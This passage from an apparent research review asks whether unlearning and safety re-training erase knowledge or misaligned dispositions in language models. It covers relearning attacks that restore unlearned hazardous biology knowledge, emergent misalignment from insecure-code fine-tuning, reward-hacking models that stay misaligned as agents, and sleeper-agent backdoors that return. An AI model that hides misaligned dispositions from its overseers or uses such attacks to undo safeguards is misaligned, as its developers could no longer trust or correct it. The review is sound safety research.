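Most research on erasure concerns knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model regains a fact after training on that fact, the training may simply have taught it again. They avoid this problem by using facts that have nothing to do with one another. After making a model unlearn all of them, they retrain it on 628 and test it on 157 others. The retraining can't teach the 157, so if the model gets them right, it must still have known them. Their measure is

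recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

The recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining in Llama 3 8B was at least 88% with each of three unlearning methods. Guessing inflates this figure, because each question has four options. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

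Two checks make the test more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid knowledge in a model. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn them, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. In the other, they retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%.

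The main exception also came from the invented birthdays. When the model had learned them by ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, compared with at least 25% from guessing alone. This is one dataset, and failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove it is gone, since each fact might be hidden separately. But most dispositions learned from a few examples also come from fine-tuning, so later training may erase them more completely than it erases what the model learned in pretraining.

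Later studies have mostly confirmed that unlearned knowledge returns quickly. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning reduced Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. Training on 100 related examples raised it to 61.0% in 25 steps and 64.5% in 100. The paper proposes a new method that slowed this return but did not prevent it, with a score of 58.4% after 100 steps.

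*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why relearning can bring back what a model has unlearned. Existing unlearning methods mainly change the strongest directions in the model's activations, which relearning easily restores, and leave the weaker directions largely unchanged. A method that targeted the weaker directions reduced the recovery.

Fine-tuning can restore forgotten material even when the training data doesn't contain it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology also brought back unlearned knowledge of computer security, though fine-tuning on irrelevant text did not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that even separate, harmless data can restore forgotten content, and attributed this to syntax. The findings may be compatible, because text on a harmless subject can still share sentence structure with the forgotten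 text.

Some of these results lack a comparison with a model that never saw the data. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model returned after one to three gradient steps of training on the secret itself. The unedited model needed two. This shows that the edits gave no protection, but not that the secret survived them, because a model that had never seen it might also learn it in a few steps. A probe provides better evidence that it survived, since it could still detect the secret perfectly inside the edited model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) does include a model retrained without the data. The paper's method resisted relearning better than three older methods, but not as well as the retrained model did.

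Unlearning can also appear to succeed because it has damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed the internal structure of 11 versions of a Llama model. Versions with larger changes on the target subject tended to regain more knowledge (a correlation of 0.65), so a large internal change does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone. A second measurement, on general material, helped to identify models that seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had broken them.

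### Models that never saw the material

A model that never learned something gives an idea of how models behave when it is absent rather than hidden. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The models did about as well on other subjects as one trained on unfiltered text.

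O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' biology knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's activations on dangerous subjects.

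The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt supplied it, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. But the filtered models resisted retraining for far longer than a model that regains most of its lost score in 25 steps, which suggests that unlearning usually leaves much of the knowledge in place.

Dispositions may not work this way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not from acquiring tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact. When they tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content, these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered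 text.

The safety-pretrained model that Shang and colleagues tested came from the same project, but it kept its safety better through mathematics training. Two things may explain the apparent contradiction. The model's pretraining text included unsafe documents rewritten as refusals and educational articles, so it had seen many examples of good behaviour as well as fewer examples of bad. Training on mathematics also weakens safety less than training on harmful data does. Perhaps developers can keep a fact out of a model by removing documents, but must add documents to establish a disposition.

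Deeb and Roger's test doesn't transfer directly to dispositions either. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, but training on some hostile answers can make others more likely, even in a model that has never been hostile. Hostility is a disposition because it spreads in this way. Hostile answers to new questions therefore don't prove that the hostility was there all along. A researcher has to compare how quickly it appears with how quickly it appears in a control model that never had the original hostile fine-tuning. The control's pretraining data will also have included villains, so the comparison can show only whether the effect of that fine-tuning is gone.

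### Cues from the original training

Dubiński and colleagues tested more directly whether repaired models misbehave when a prompt resembles the original fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. The researchers found a similar pattern with other harmless data and in DeepSeek-V3.1.

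So a very small effect remained after the repair. They trained three models and sampled 100 answers from each model to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about 10 answers out of 2,400. Those answers were mostly to two of the questions. In Betley and colleagues' original work, a coding context raised the rate from 20% to 65% before any repair.

The order of training seems to matter a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the same cue could bring out misalignment in more than a fifth of answers. Good data that comes after the bad data isn't mixed with bad examples, so it can weaken the bad behaviour more generally.

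A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss, found a much larger return. Its models had become misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment on chat-like tests to zero, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the models acted as agents. The safety training had apparently worked mainly in the setting it covered. A developer who doesn't know where a model learned to misbehave could easily leave that setting out of the safety training.

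### Traces and edits inside the model

A repaired model can also still differ internally from the original. When Wang and colleagues re-aligned GPT-4o with correct health advice, misaligned answers nearly disappeared, but the "toxic persona" feature became less active without returning to its original level.

This is suggestive but hard to interpret, because the feature can also be more active than usual in a model that gives no misaligned answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* more generally warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network. Failing to find it isn't conclusive either. Deeb and Roger note that after one popular unlearning method, probes performed poorly, but carefully written prompts could still bring out the knowledge.

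If a specific part of a model's internals carries a disposition, a developer might try to remove that part. Nadaf tried three weight edits based on the persona subspace he had found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and all three failed.

The first edit was meant to remove a general tendency towards recklessness while keeping the ability to portray a reckless character. It seemed to damage the ability more than the tendency, though the test was too weak to rule out the opposite. In the second edit, Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning weight change that lay in the subspace from each of three misaligned models. That part was only 0.3% of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment in any of them.

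The third edit gave the clearest result. Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the model's activations. He then added the persona direction back to the activations at increasing strength to find the dose that would bring misalignment back. If the edit had removed the disposition, he should have needed a larger dose. But the edited model responded at the same dose as the unedited one, 0.15, and the response then rose about 21% more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the carrier again from the edited model, about 97% of it had re-formed inside the subspace he had cleared.

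An inoculation-style prompt also pushed the edited model past the threshold Nadaf used for a return, though he tried it at only one dose.

These results show that this kind of edit doesn't work, but they don't rule out others. All three edits translated the subspace into weights in the same way, and the resulting directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as little as random ones would. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in other weight directions, which Nadaf did not try to edit afterwards. The dose test shows that the edited model can still be made misaligned, but not that it kept a memory of the bad training, because adding the persona direction makes even the original model misaligned. Nadaf also measured the effects of the edits by the probability the model assigned to prepared answers, not by judging what it wrote.

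Blocking one internal route to misalignment during training may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained a set of features linked to misalignment while a model trained on bad data. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment emerged as training continued. Nadaf's stricter method, which projects the persona subspace out during training, still worked after a second epoch.

### How far does the comparison with extinction go?

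Animal researchers distinguish four ways in which an extinguished response can return. Three have a reasonably close counterpart in language models.

| Return in animals | Nearest counterpart in a model | Evidence for dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal, in a different place from extinction | Prompts that resemble the original training data | A very small return in one study, and up to 70% of the earlier misalignment in another |
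| Rapid reacquisition, when the original pairings resume | Relearning faster than a control, or than the first time | Faster relearning, mainly of good behaviour |
| Reinstatement, after the outcome occurs alone | A little training on bad examples from another field | Little direct evidence, though unlearned knowledge can return this way |
| Spontaneous recovery, after time has passed | No true counterpart | None |

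Renewal is the closest match, because testing either MacDiarmid and colleagues' models or Bouton and King's rats in the setting where they were treated would have made the treatment look more effective than it was.

Reinstatement would be fairly easy to test in a model. Researchers could misalign it by training it on insecure code, repair it, and then train it on a few examples of bad medical advice. If it became hostile faster than a control that had never been trained on insecure code, some effect of that training would have survived the repair.

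Spontaneous recovery has no true counterpart in language models because their weights don't change with time alone. Time can matter only through something else that changes, such as a date in the prompt or further training. The nearest case is in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, where some backdoors faded and then came back while the same harmless training continued. Nobody had shown the models the bad behaviour again, but their weights were still changing.

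Clean training also differs from extinction because it usually leaves out the cue, which is more like teaching the animal about other things. Counter-training that pairs the trigger with a normal answer is closer to extinction, but the developer has to know the trigger to do it.

Hidden dispositions are easier to study in models than in animals because testing a model leaves its weights unchanged. Every test of an animal's extinguished fear presents the cue again without the shock, which may weaken the fear further. Researchers can also make identical copies of a model and give each one different training.

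A developer can also restore a copy of the model saved before the bad training began. This erases the disposition completely, but it also erases everything useful the model has learned since then. It works only if the developer kept a copy and knows when the problem started.
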